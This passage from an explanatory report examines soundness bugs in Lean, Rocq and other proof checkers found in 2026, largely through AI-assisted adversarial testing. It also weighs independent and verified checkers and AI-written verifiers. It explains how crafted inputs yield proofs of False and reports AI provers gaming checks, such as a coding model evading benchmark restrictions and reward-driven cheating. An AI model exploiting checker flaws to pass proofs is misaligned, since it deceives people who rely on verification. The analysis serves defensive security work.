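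| Question | Answer on its own | Answer after the first two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Is a equal to b? | Yes | Yes |
| Is b equal to c? | Yes | Yes |
| Is a equal to c? | No | Yes |

The late "yes" is correct because a equals b and b equals c. The early "no" is only an oversight, and by itself it might make the kernel reject a good proof. The problem arose when the kernel got both answers while building one thing.

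That thing was the recursor of an inductive type. A recursor has a type and a computation rule that must match. Suppose that, for the natural numbers, the type required a step function with two arguments, n and the value already computed for n, but the rule supplied only n. According to its type, the recursor would return a finished value, but the rule would produce a function that still needed its second argument.

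A specially constructed input used the changing answers to create a mismatch between type and rule, then used that mismatch to prove False. An OpenAI agent later built two different exploits. Nanoda rejects both, and so does *lean-inductive-models*, a new tool by Joachim Breitner.

Lean's developers replaced the groups with a plain list of answered pairs, so that earlier questions no longer influence later ones. They also closed a more general gap. The kernel had been adding its own recursors to the environment without checking them, on the assumption that it had built them correctly. It now confirms that each rule produces a result of the promised type. (Checking that the result has some type would not be enough, because an unfinished function has a perfectly good type of its own.)

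### A counter that started again

The other bug was outside the kernel's logic. Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs, counts how many places refer to each object. When the count falls to zero, the runtime frees the object's memory for reuse.

The reference count had 32 bits, and the runtime didn't check whether it had reached its maximum. If the counter ran only from 0 to 255, it would wrap round to 0 when 256 places referred to an object. Adding one more reference and then removing it would return the count to 0, and the runtime would free the object while 256 places still referred to it. Other data can then move into the same memory, and the kernel may read that data as the term it was checking.

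Overflowing a 32-bit counter takes billions of references, but it was possible on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, and it could lead to a proof of False. Lean now freezes a count that overflows, so the runtime never frees the object. This is safe but wastes a little memory. Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, never had the problem.

Reviewing the kernel's inference rules would not have found this bug, because the kernel would have accepted False even if the rules and the code for them were correct. The fault was in the layer below. The same August release also addressed another part of that layer, the external library GMP, which Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Some of Lean's Linux releases came with an old version of GMP whose bugs could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean now requires a newer version. By default, it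 also rejects any number that takes up more than 128 megabytes, partly to keep the arithmetic within a well-tested range.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three of OpenAI's bugs need a deliberately constructed input, and ordinary Lean source code doesn't trigger them. This is reassuring for a library like Mathlib, whose authors weren't trying to break anything, but much less so for a proof from an unknown author.

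### Who found what

| Date | System | Finder | Layer | Was comparator affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Lean before 4.20.0 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Missing warning for `apply?` | Probably not |
| March 2026 | Rocq | Stérin with Claude Opus 4.6 | Checker, seven proofs of False | Not applicable |
| March 2026 | nanoda and Lean4Lean | Stérin with Claude Opus 4.6 | Independent checkers, two and one | Not by these alone |
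| May 2026 | Lean | A coding model in FormalQualBench | The benchmark's restrictions | No, it caught the attempt |
| July 2026 | Lean | Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Kernel, free variables (#14484) | No |
| July 2026 | Lean | Kumar with AI assistance | Kernel, nested inductive types (#14576) | Yes |
| August 2026 | Lean | Not named | Kernel, expressions for Prop (#14613) | Yes |
| August 2026 | Lean | Selsam with OpenAI's models | Kernel, equality cache (#14806) | Not stated |
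| August 2026 | Lean | Selsam with OpenAI's models | Kernel, test for statements (#14807) | Not stated |
| August 2026 | Lean | Selsam with OpenAI's models | Runtime, reference count (#14838) | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Lean | Trail of Bits with GPT-5.6 | Compiled evaluation | No, unless the user permits an extra axiom |

The dates for the bugs in Lean's kernel and runtime are the dates they were fixed. Comparator runs the official kernel on the exported proof, so the bugs OpenAI found would affect it if the inputs that trigger them survive the export. Users who had turned on nanoda would have been protected from the cache and counter bugs.

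Stérin and OpenAI were deliberately looking for bugs. OpenAI found its three through what Lean's developers call "AI adversarial testing". It is less clear whether Hulin and Kumar set out to break a kernel or came across their bugs while using a model for something else. Trail of Bits came across the bug in compiled evaluation while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

The other two cases, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs and the coding model's attempt in FormalQualBench, arose without anyone asking for them, and both involve the layers outside the kernel. This is roughly what one would expect, because a model can write `apply?` by chance but is very unlikely to overflow a 32-bit counter that way. Training runs may still have hit kernel bugs that never became public, since a developer who looks only at the rate of accepted proofs could miss one.

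### Soundness bugs before AI

Proof assistants had soundness bugs long before AI systems searched for them. Rocq's developers keep a list of such bugs that goes back to version 8.0. The edition for version 8.20, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, predates the 2026 discoveries and contains 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones, and one more that the developers fixed but think nobody could have exploited.

The largest group, 19 of the 49, is in the code that compares and evaluates terms, much of which exists for speed. One evaluator confused the constructors of an inductive type if the type had more than 256 of them. Another could translate two different Rocq names into the same OCaml name, and it ended up treating True and False as the same. The bugs in Isabelle's evaluator and Lean's equality cache are of the same kind.

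Some of the bugs lasted for years. Rocq's developers introduced one in the rules for reasoning about inductive types in May 2006 and fixed it in January 2014. People who worked on Rocq itself are credited with finding most of the bugs. Tassi found one by running the separate checker, then called `coqchk`, over a large mathematical library.

The list also rates the risk of many bugs, often by whether somebody could trigger them by accident. One fixed bug has the note "unprobable by chance". The developers write that an unfixed memory error is unlikely to do more than crash the program "outside a deliberate attack". These judgments made sense when nearly everyone who used Rocq wanted their proofs to be right, but they are much less reassuring when the proofs come from an untrusted author.

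VulnCheck now has an advisory for one of the six unfixed bugs, in which Rocq's list of assumptions can omit that a proof relied on switching off a check. Rocq's developers had already rated the bug a moderate risk for people who don't run the separate checker, which catches it. The 2026 advisories therefore include some old bugs and shouldn't all be counted as new discoveries.

Isabelle has had bugs too. Its creator, Paulson, acknowledged this in his July post on Machine Logic about the Collatz case, and added that "for all I know, a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow".

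### What the counts say about relative safety

The number of known bugs depends on how hard people have looked. In the summer of 2026, people with strong models examined Lean closely. A proof assistant that has had no such attention, and has no public bug list like Rocq's, could look safer only because nobody has examined it. Each fix makes the current version a little better than the one in which people found the bug, so a long list of repaired bugs can be a good sign for users who keep up to date.

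A count of zero bugs is even weaker evidence. Claude found none in Lean's official kernel in March. By the end of August, Lean's developers had fixed eight soundness bugs, and a possible ninth, in the kernel and the code it relies on. Presumably at least some of these were already there in March.

It also isn't obvious what to count. One fault in the equality cache yielded two exploits, so seven proofs of False need not mean seven separate faults. The bugs also differ in importance, since a user of comparator could ignore Hulin's bug but not Kumar's.

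The overlap between searches would be more informative than the totals. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. If one search of a kernel found six bugs, an independent search found four, and three were found by both, this method would give an estimate of 6 × 4 / 3, or eight bugs, of which seven would be known. With only one in common, the estimate would be 24.

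This would work only if both searches examined the same version of the kernel, before anyone fixed the bugs found in the first search. The method also assumes that every bug is equally easy to find, which is certainly false. Two models with similar training would probably find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones, so the estimate would be too low.

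## How much do independent and verified checkers reduce the risk?

Checking each proof with a second program is an obvious precaution if a kernel probably has undiscovered bugs, but both programs can accept the same false proof. In July 2026, this happened with Lean's official kernel and nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker.

### The Collatz case

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the proof, and the axiom listing showed nothing unusual.

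On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, according to their postmortem as quoted by skybrian, and release 4.32.2 is also dated 28 July. Brossard (2026) wrote in a security advisory on 2 August, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, that no stable release contained the fix, but the release notes contradict this. Brossard had also built his own proof that 0 = 1 and found that replaying it through Lean's kernel did not catch the error, as expected, because replay runs the same kernel again.

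The missing check concerned nested inductive types, such as trees whose nodes contain lists of trees. As *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains, the kernel temporarily turns a nested type into several types that refer to one another. For these trees, it creates an auxiliary type of "tree lists" and handles the two together.

Suppose the nodes contain labelled lists instead, and each label is supposed to be a number, but nothing inside the list uses it. The label then disappears from the auxiliary type. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but not the label, so a metaprogram could put an ill-formed expression in the label and make the kernel accept a proof of False. Ordinary source code couldn't do this because the elaborator checks the label, and the repaired kernel now checks it too.

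Nanoda did check that spot, but it had a bug in how it handled projections, which are expressions that pick one field out of a record. A projection names the type of record it applies to, and nanoda didn't check that the name was right. Jeremy Chen had reported the bug, and a fix was available about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof therefore passed an old copy of nanoda but should have failed on an up-to-date one.

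Bugs in two checkers don't usually combine like this, because a proof that exploits a bug in Lean's kernel will normally fail in nanoda, and vice versa. But Lean's kernel never checked the label, so a proof could use any label that nanoda would wrongly accept. The Lean Language Reference warns that the Lean bug could be paired in this way with unrelated bugs in other checkers.

People disagree about whether it was a coincidence that both bugs came to light in the same month. Kumar thinks it was, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find the bugs had just become available. Patrick Hulin's discovery of another kernel bug with GPT-5.6 Sol, which Lean's developers fixed on 22 July, fits Breitner's explanation. Both explanations could be true, and either one makes relying on two checkers riskier. An attacker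 can learn from a published fix for one checker how to fool people who haven't updated, and a new model may find bugs in both checkers at about the same time.

### How often nanoda caught what Lean's kernel missed

Bug #14807, also fixed that summer, is a clearer example of two checkers failing together. To stop programs from extracting data from a proof, Lean's kernel has to work out whether a value's type is a statement. A specially built term caused this calculation to get stuck. The kernel then treated the type as not being a statement and switched the protection off, when it should have rejected the term.

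Nanoda accepted the resulting proof of False. The Lean Language Reference mentions no separate bug in nanoda this time, so both programs may well have contained the same mistake. Lean's developers believe that Carneiro's lean4lean did not contain it.

A second checker could matter for five of the bugs that Lean's developers fixed in July and August, because an attacker could exploit them without running code in the kernel's process:

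| Bug in Lean's official kernel or runtime | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Nested inductive types (#14576, the Collatz case) | An old copy accepted the proof | Had the same bug |
| Expressions for Prop (#14613) | Gives protection | Not stated |
| Equality cache (#14806) | Rejects both known exploits | Not stated |
| Test for statements (#14807) | Accepted the proof | Believed unaffected |
| Reference count (#14838) | Unaffected | Probably affected, since it uses Lean's runtime |

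An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught four of the five, and a copy more than a week old would have caught three. Running nanoda was clearly worthwhile, but missing one or two in five is far worse than people might hope for from an independent checker.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one invalid proof in a thousand. If their failures are independent, the chance that both accept a given invalid proof is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

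The general formula is the chance that one checker fails multiplied by the chance that the other fails on the same proof. Independence means that this second chance is still 1 in 1,000. It is higher if the checkers share code, or if their authors misunderstood the same rule. Suppose some share of each checker's failures has a common cause that always defeats both, and the rest are independent:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Invalid proofs that pass both checkers |
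|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the 10% row, for example, 1 proof in 10,000 gets past both checkers through the common cause. Independent failures add less than one in a million, so the common cause accounts for nearly all of the risk. Using checkers that share fewer mistakes would therefore help much more than making each checker more reliable in its own way.

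The five Lean bugs suggest that nanoda fails in 20% to 40% of the cases where Lean's kernel fails. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and people found most of these bugs by deliberately attacking Lean's kernel. If the rate were 20%, adding nanoda would cut the risk by a factor of five, compared with a factor of 1,000 if its failures were independent of the kernel's and occurred at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

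This reasoning assumes that invalid proofs arrive at random. But a developer training a prover may generate a million invalid proofs. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both checkers, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Training can then reinforce whatever produced that proof.

An author that deliberately searches for a false proof that both checkers wrongly accept can discard failed attempts in private and submit only one that works. However rare such proofs are, the author succeeds if it can find one. The risk therefore depends on how often both checkers have bugs that the author could find and combine. Suppose each has such a bug on 10% of days. If the days are independent, both have one on 1% of days, or three or four days a year, and the author still needs a single proof that exploits both. If a new model exposes bugs in both checkers in the same week, the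 overlap could be much longer.

Updating quickly helps with bugs that are already public. The Collatz proof depended on a bug in nanoda that had already been fixed, so a user running the new version would have been safe even though nobody yet knew about the bug in Lean.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

In June 2026, Lean's developers argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs "that neither would catch alone". On the Lean Kernel Arena website, anyone can submit a checker to be run on a shared set of tests. In February, Breitner (2026) counted five separate checkers there, only three of them complete. By mid-November, Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* listed at least 14 besides Lean's own. They are written in languages that include Haskell, C#, Solidity (used for blockchain contracts) and TeX (used by mathematicians to typeset papers).

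Lean Kernel Arena's tests seem to include 97 invalid files that a checker must reject, 150 valid ones that it must accept, and 30 where either answer is allowed. Lean's kernel gives the right answer on every file that has one, according to *Checker "official"*. *Checker "nanoda"* shows that nanoda also rejects all 97 invalid files but fails on two valid ones, apparently because of unusual numbering in the files.

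These scores mostly show how the checkers handle known mistakes. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, for instance, covers the check that was missing in the Collatz case. Such tests keep an old bug from coming back and alert developers of new checkers to it. They can't measure how many bugs remain that nobody has thought of.

Lean's kernel and nanoda disagree on five of the 30 optional tests, and both run out of time on two. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, a nested type uses a fixed value where its own parameter should be. Lean's kernel rejects this and nanoda accepts it. Careful programmers can write checkers that differ on such cases, partly because Lean 4's logic has no complete written definition. A user who requires both checkers to accept a proof gets the stricter answer, but may occasionally have a valid proof rejected.

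There are also fewer independent checkers than the list suggests. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, Carneiro based lean4lean directly on the C++ kernel, so it is "not really an independent implementation", which is how it got the Collatz bug. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* and *Checker "sonanoda"*, those two programs started as copies of nanoda, so a proof that passes all three has passed checkers that share a good deal of code. All the checkers also read files from the same export program.

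Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates complicated inductive types, which have been the source of some of the worst bugs, into simpler declarations. A checker can then confirm the translation without needing all the complicated rules. HOL Light and Isabelle similarly build inductive types outside their kernels. An error in the translation should usually cause a failure instead of a false theorem. A checker called ind-models, which appears to be this tool, has a perfect score on the arena's compulsory tests.

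Checkers are now fast enough that it is practical to use more than one for a final verdict. On the arena's computer, Lean's kernel takes 33.7 minutes to check all of Mathlib. Nanoda takes 16 minutes using four threads, and ind-models takes 36 minutes.

### What it means to prove a checker correct

People can also try to prove that a checker has no soundness bugs. Such a proof could show that the program follows the rules of its logic, that those rules never lead to a contradiction, or both. The Collatz bug was a failure of the program, since Lean's rules don't allow ill-formed labels. If Lean's rules were inconsistent, every correct checker would accept a proof of False.

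Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can prove about the rules, because it shows that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A proof in Lean's logic that a correct Lean checker accepts only true statements would imply that the checker never accepts False, and therefore that Lean's logic is consistent. Such a proof can exist only if Lean's logic is inconsistent, since an inconsistent logic proves everything.

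A proof that the rules are consistent has to assume something that the logic can't prove. Set theorists often assume that larger sets exist. Mario Carneiro's consistency proof for Lean, which *Lean4Lean* cites, assumes standard set theory plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is a size so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it. Lean has an endless series of universes, each closed under similar operations, so Carneiro interprets each one as a set of inaccessible size. Any single Lean proof mentions only finitely many universes, so a finite number of these cardinals is enough for it.

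Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a kernel's code follows its logical rules. Such a proof is more useful than a proof that the rules are consistent when an AI system is looking for mistakes in the kernel, because the known bugs in Lean 4's kernel have been in the code.

### Four verification projects

John Harrison published an early verification of this kind in *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006). He used HOL Light to prove that the inference rules in a detailed model of its kernel never lead to a contradiction. The proof interprets each type as a set and shows that every rule derives only true statements from true statements, so no sequence of rules can produce False, which isn't true under this interpretation.

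Harrison dealt with Gödel's theorem by proving two versions. In one, he removed HOL Light's axiom that an infinite type exists from the logic he was examining, but kept it in the logic he was working in. In the other, he examined the full logic but added an axiom to the one he was working in. The full logic has an infinite type, the type of all its subsets, the type of all subsets of that type, and so on without end. To interpret them all, Harrison needed one set larger than every one of these types, and HOL Light can't prove that such a set exists.

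His model left out definitions, which were behind Isabelle's circularity bug. Kumar, with Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens, later added them. This work led to Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented in 2022. (This is the same Ramana Kumar who published the false Collatz proof.)

Candle's correctness theorem states that every theorem its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. Its developers wrote Candle in CakeML, a version of ML whose compiler has its own proof that the machine code does what the source code says. The correctness theorem also covers any tactics a user types in, so its proof had to show that no CakeML program can forge a value of the theorem type. CakeML has no equivalent of OCaml's unsafe relabelling function, which breaks this guarantee in HOL Light.

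A correctness proof like Candle's also rules out failures like Lean's reference-count bug, because CakeML's compiler proof covers memory management. But Candle checks proofs in HOL Light's logic, so it can't check Mathlib or the Lean proofs that AI companies publish.

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a project to describe Rocq's logic inside Rocq. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used it to write a type checker and prove that the checker accepts exactly the terms that the formal rules allow. They published the full account in 2025. While working on the proof, they found that Rocq's own kernel sometimes rejected valid terms, and Rocq's developers then fixed the problem.

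Sozeau and colleagues assume that every calculation on a well-typed term eventually finishes. Gödel's theorem is relevant here because this assumption implies that the logic is consistent. If False had a proof without extra axioms, calculating it would have to end in a constructor of False, and False has none. They also assume the guard condition for recursive functions, so their proof would not have caught the 2026 bugs in Rocq's guard checker.

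Lean4Lean aims to do something similar for Lean. Carneiro has written the checker, and it can check Mathlib, but he and others are still proving that it follows Lean's rules. By autumn 2026, inductive types, especially nested ones, were among the last parts without a finished formal treatment. The Collatz bug was in this part, and Lean4Lean had copied the bug from the official kernel. If the formal rules are right, completing the proof should either expose any remaining bug of this kind or show that there is none.

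| Project | What the proof covers | Main gaps | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison, 2006 | The logic and a model of the kernel | Definitions and the actual OCaml program | HOL Light, which checked the proof, and OCaml |
| Candle | The logic, source code and machine code | Whether readers understand the printed theorems correctly | HOL4, which checked the proof, a model of the processor, the operating system and the hardware |
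| MetaRocq | The source code of a type checker | Modules, the guard condition and some typing features | Rocq, the assumption about calculations, and the tools that compile the checker |
| Lean4Lean | Parts of the source code | Inductive types, among others | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime |

Verification and independent checking work well together because formally verifying a checker can rule out many mistakes in it at once, while a separately written checker may catch a mistake in the formal rules or in the tools that compiled the verified one.

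### Does checking the checker ever end?

Each of these projects leaves some other proof assistant or some hardware unverified. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that this will always be so. DeMillo and Lipton have made related arguments since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticism and reuse. The 2026 paper applies that view of proof to the 162 Lean-checked manuscripts from OpenAI's October release.

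They write that to accept those manuscripts, a mathematician has to trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the Lean compiler and the people who wrote the kernel. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that a compiler can insert a hidden flaw into the programs it builds, including new versions of itself, without leaving any trace in the source code. Verifying the kernel would still require trusting the program that checked the verification.

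Adding independent or verified checkers never gives complete certainty, and Gödel's theorem is a further reason to think so. Lean's home page has been fairly criticised for claiming that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness", since the kernel accepted proofs of False in the summer of 2026.

But their list includes the model's reasoning and its translation of the proof into Lean, which nobody has to trust because the kernel will normally reject the result if either is wrong. Only the translation of the theorem's statement and definitions needs a separate check.

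The remaining trust also gets easier to justify as people add different kinds of evidence. To go unnoticed, a flaw hidden in the C++ compiler that builds Lean's kernel would also have to affect nanoda, which has different source code and a different compiler. David A. Wheeler later used the same idea in a proposed defence against Thompson's attack, where people rebuild the suspect compiler with an unrelated one and compare the results. Neither these methods nor human referees give certainty, and DeMillo and Lipton don't claim that referees do.

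The paper's best evidence against independent checkers is the Collatz case. The paper says nanoda missed the error because of "shared architectural blind spots", and cites Paulson's post on Machine Logic. In the opening of that post, Paulson says only that nanoda "somehow" didn't detect the error. Lean's developers say that the official kernel and nanoda had two unrelated bugs.

The repair, which made Lean's kernel type-check the expression it had been skipping, supports the developers' account. If the kernel had also had nanoda's bug with projections, the repair would have failed, because the kernel would have checked the expression and wrongly accepted it. Brossard's advisory may have added to the confusion by describing nanoda's bug as if it were the one in Lean's kernel.

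DeMillo and Lipton's general worry about shared failures is reasonable, but they apply it to the wrong case. Better examples are #14807, where the two checkers may have shared a mistake, and Lean4lean's copy of the Collatz bug. Their conclusion that checking with other programs merely hides the problem goes too far, because Nanoda caught most of the bugs in the official kernel that summer.

In principle, a single false lemma in a shared library could corrupt everything built on it. But Lean keeps complete proof terms, so after fixing a bug in the checker, people can recheck all of Mathlib in about half an hour and remove anything that fails. The danger lasts until someone finds the bug, which might take a long time if the false lemma is dull and no one has reason to doubt it.

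### A bet on the next false proof

Kumar's proof claimed to settle a famous problem, so people looked at it closely. In September 2026 a security researcher and a Lean programmer bet $256 on whether a false proof would fool people for longer. The security researcher wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a supposedly significant result passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it but take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

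The security researcher expects this to happen because AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat. He thinks some of the Lean bugs OpenAI found may have turned up while a model was trying to get a reward, rather than in a deliberate search. His work in security has also taught him not to trust any guarantee completely. The Rowhammer attack, for example, changes the contents of computer memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. It relies on the physics of the chip, which a proof about software would not normally cover.

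The Lean programmer agrees that there will be more soundness bugs and that AI systems will exploit them, but he is betting that people will notice quickly. Lean programmers can safely examine the exported text that comparator checks in many ways. For example, they could have Lean write the strange declaration from the Collatz proof back out as ordinary source code. Lean's elaborator would then reject it, even though the unrepaired kernel had accepted it. To go unnoticed, an exploit that gets past the kernel would also have to pass every other test that people thought to run.

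He adds that the commands needed for most tricks are distinctive and easy to search for, even when an AI system's code looks unfamiliar. His main worry is size, because people can go through a short proof by hand, but an AI system could hide a small exploit in 100 million lines.

The Collatz proof doesn't show that a false proof can withstand two days of expert attention, even though the diagnosis came three days after publication. The security researcher himself says that anyone who reviewed it could tell that it was cheating.

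The Lean programmer's opponent can win this bet more easily than a bet on kernel bugs alone, because a proof also counts as flawed if its statement is subtly wrong. The Lean programmer admits that he hasn't examined this possibility closely, and it seems the likelier way for him to lose, since it needs no bug in any checker. The terms also require only that the proof pass comparator, and they don't specify whether nanoda must be switched on.

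If he wins, that will be only modest evidence that Lean's checkers are safe, because the bet covers proofs important enough for experts to spend time on. Most AI-written proofs will never have two experienced people looking at them for 48 hours.

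## What happens when the AI writes the verifier?

A verifier is a program that people rely on to confirm that something is correct, such as a proof checker or a program that checks a timetable for clashes. AI systems now write verifiers as well as proofs. A proof checker usually rejects a proof that contains an error, but an error in a verifier can make it accept something incorrect without anyone noticing.

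People can use an AI-written verifier in four ways. They can have it produce a certificate on every run and check that certificate with a trusted checker. They can prove the verifier sound once and evaluate it in the proof kernel. They can prove it sound once, then compile it and run it at full speed. Finally, they can trust its output without a certificate or a soundness proof.

### One small verifier, used four ways

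Suppose an AI writes a program that decides whether a logical formula is unsatisfiable, which means that no choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. The formula to test requires all four of these clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Every combination of values breaks one of them, so the formula is unsatisfiable. In Lean, the program and the formula could look like this:

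```
def unsat (f : Bool → Bool → Bool) : Bool :=
  !f false false && !f false true && !f true false && !f true true

def F (x y : Bool) : Bool :=
  (x || y) && (x || !y) && (!x || y) && (!x || !y)
```

`unsat` takes any formula in two variables and answers "yes" if the formula is false for all four combinations of truth values. A faulty version might skip the first combination, where x and y are both false. Without clause 1, that combination satisfies the remaining three clauses, but the faulty version still answers "yes".

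To use certificates, the user asks for a refutation along with the answer. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) refutes these four clauses in two steps. Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint "1, 2". If x were false, clause 1 would make y true, and clause 2 would then be false. Step 6 adds a contradiction, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Since x is true by step 5, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 is then false. A checker only has to follow the hints. Without clause 1, no valid refutation exists, so the faulty program can't supply one.

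For the second way, someone has to prove a soundness theorem about the program:

```
theorem unsat_sound (f : Bool → Bool → Bool) (h : unsat f = true) :
    ∀ x y, f x y = false := by
  intro x y
  cases x <;> cases y <;> simp_all [unsat]

theorem F_unsat : ∀ x y, F x y = false := unsat_sound F rfl
```

The first theorem covers every formula in two variables. The second applies it to F. There, `rfl` makes the kernel evaluate `unsat F` and confirm that the result is "yes". The first proof would fail for the faulty program, because nothing rules out the case where x and y are both false.

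The third way keeps the soundness theorem but replaces `rfl` with `by native_decide`, which compiles `unsat` and runs it. The fourth way has no theorem, and the user runs the program and trusts its output.

| Use of the verifier | What happens to the faulty version | What the user trusts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate on every run | The checker rejects its certificate | The certificate checker | A certificate for every answer |
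| Proved once, run in the kernel | The soundness proof fails | The proof kernel | One proof, then slow runs |
| Proved once, compiled and run | The soundness proof fails | The kernel, the compiler and the compiled libraries | One proof, then fast runs |
| Trusted unproved | It gives wrong answers | The whole program | Testing |

In every row, the user also has to trust that F is the formula they meant. The soundness theorem doesn't rule out wrong refusals, so a program that always answers "no" satisfies it.

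### Certificates for answers that nobody can inspect

A SAT solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula like F, often one with millions of clauses. If it finds some, anyone can check them. If it reports that none exist, there are no values to check. This is often the answer people care about, because "unsatisfiable" may mean that no attack on a system exists.

The hinted refutation above is in the LRAT format, which *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced. A solver first writes a proof that lists new clauses without the reasons they follow. A fast, unverified tool then adds hints, which a verified checker uses to check the proof. Nobody has to trust the tool, because the checker checks the final version of the proof. Since only that version matters, it does no harm if the tool turns an incorrect proof into a correct one.

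Some solvers now write the hints themselves. *Happy Ending* (2024) uses one called CaDiCaL to prove that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. CaDiCaL passed its proof to a verified checker while still solving, which added little time and avoided storing huge files. The mathematicians also had to check their simplifications of the problem and confirm that their cases covered every possibility, since the checked proofs only concern the formulas that the solver received.

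The certificate checker needs a soundness proof as much as any other verifier does. Philipp found three unverified checkers that accepted refutations of satisfiable formulas. One did not confirm that the hints of the last step led to a contradiction. Another mishandled clauses that are always true, and the third read numbers with a leading zero as base 8, so it mistook one variable for another. Verification doesn't have to make a checker slow, since Philipp's verified LRAT checker ran about as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single thread, although he measured this on a laptop that was busy with other work.

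A valid certificate can also belong to the wrong problem. Philipp gave a solver called Sundance a file that assumes x = 1, withdraws the assumption, and then assumes x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, reported a contradiction, and produced a correct proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. A verified checker correctly accepted the proof. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original problem itself rather than rely on the solver's version, much as comparator uses a trusted copy of the statement.

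### When the compiled program differs from the proved one

The kernel can evaluate `unsat` on two variables instantly, but each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so 30 variables give more than a billion. People have long disagreed about how much it helps to prove a procedure correct and then run it. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) recall that John Harrison's 1995 survey found no case where this approach had made an infeasible proof feasible, though it sometimes saved a lot of time. They also note that the later proof of the four-colour theorem relied on it.

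Compiled code is much faster than evaluation in the kernel. Kyle Miller explained on Lean's forum in May 2025 that, at the time, `native_decide` gave the kernel a lemma that made it run the compiled program during the check. According to Lean's documentation, the tactic now runs the program itself and, if the answer is "yes", adds that answer as an axiom.

A verifier's compiled program may not do what its logical definition says. Lean's `implemented_by` attribute lets a programmer give the compiler separate code for a function without proving that it agrees with the definition. An AI could therefore supply a genuine soundness proof for one program while Lean runs another. One Lean user considers this a bigger problem than the size of the compiler, and suggests a version of `native_decide` that refuses such replacements unless someone has proved them equal to the original. Ammanamanchi and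 colleagues report that replacements of this kind have already led to proofs of False.

The case Trail of Bits published in September 2026 was an accident of the same sort. Lean's library has a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string, so ordinary evaluation could prove that the piece was empty and `native_decide` could prove that it wasn't. Trail of Bits used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged a fix for the unsafe memory access about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days.

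The kernel had made no mistake, and the axiom listing showed the extra axiom. But a soundness proof would not have protected a verifier that used this function, because the proof covers the logical definition, not the compiled code. If `unsat` had read its formulas from a text file this way, `unsat_sound` would still have been true, but the compiled program might have checked the wrong text.

Lean's `bv_decide` tactic, which settles questions about fixed-width binary numbers, reduces how much users must trust. A SAT solver does the search and produces a certificate, which compiled Lean code checks. A participant in a February 2026 discussion with Breitner said that users don't need to trust the solver at all, but they do trust the code that checks the certificate. Each use of the tactic adds an axiom because of that trust in the checking code.

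Verifiers that run outside a proof assistant face a similar gap between the code that was proved correct and the program that runs. *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) describes SHRUTI, a proof checker that its developers verified in Coq and then translated into OCaml. Unverified code around it read the files and prepared the proofs, so a mistake there could give the checker the wrong formula. The projects in CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* remove the need to trust the compiler by extending the correctness proof to the machine code.

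### Verifiers that rest on a solver's word

Many program verifiers work in the fourth way, at least in part. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, turns each claim about a program into a question such as "is there an input for which this function returns the wrong result?" It passes the question to Z3, an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with arithmetic and other theories. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" every time, Verus accepts the program without checking a proof, so a wrong "unsatisfiable" leads to a false guarantee.

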